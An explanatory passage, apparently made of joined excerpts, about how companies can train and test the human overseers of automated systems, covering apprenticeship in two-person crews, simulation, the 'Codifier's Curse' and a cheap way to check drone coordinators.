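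A two-person crew offers a third way to learn, because the junior pilot or conductor does useful work beside someone more experienced and sees how that person handles unusual events. If a regulator allows one-person crews, it should ask where future captains and engineers will get this experience. But keeping a second seat on every crew just for training would be expensive, and a company would probably need far fewer trainees than that.

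Simulation is probably best for coordinators and remote assistants, because they have to respond quickly to a limited range of emergencies. Reviewers and investigators need to recognize problems that nobody has seen before, so they probably need more real work.

Training people for these jobs is also risky, because experts help to automate their own work. Every time a reviewer corrects an AI's answer, the company can use the correction to train the next version. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse". Refusing to take part would achieve little, because another expert would accept the money. A student who begins ten years of training now can't be sure the job will still exist at the end, which is another reason for companies or governments to share the cost.

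However a company instructs its overseers, someone should test whether the instruction works. Johann Laux, who studies human oversight, describes the usual shortcut in a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute. A company gives the overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors, then ticks a box to record that it has provided instructions. Laux would test afterward whether the overseer can use the instructions, but he concedes that this is slow and expensive.

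A drone company could test a trainee coordinator fairly cheaply by showing the trainee recordings of 50 flights, a few with a known fault, and counting how many faults they noticed in time to act.
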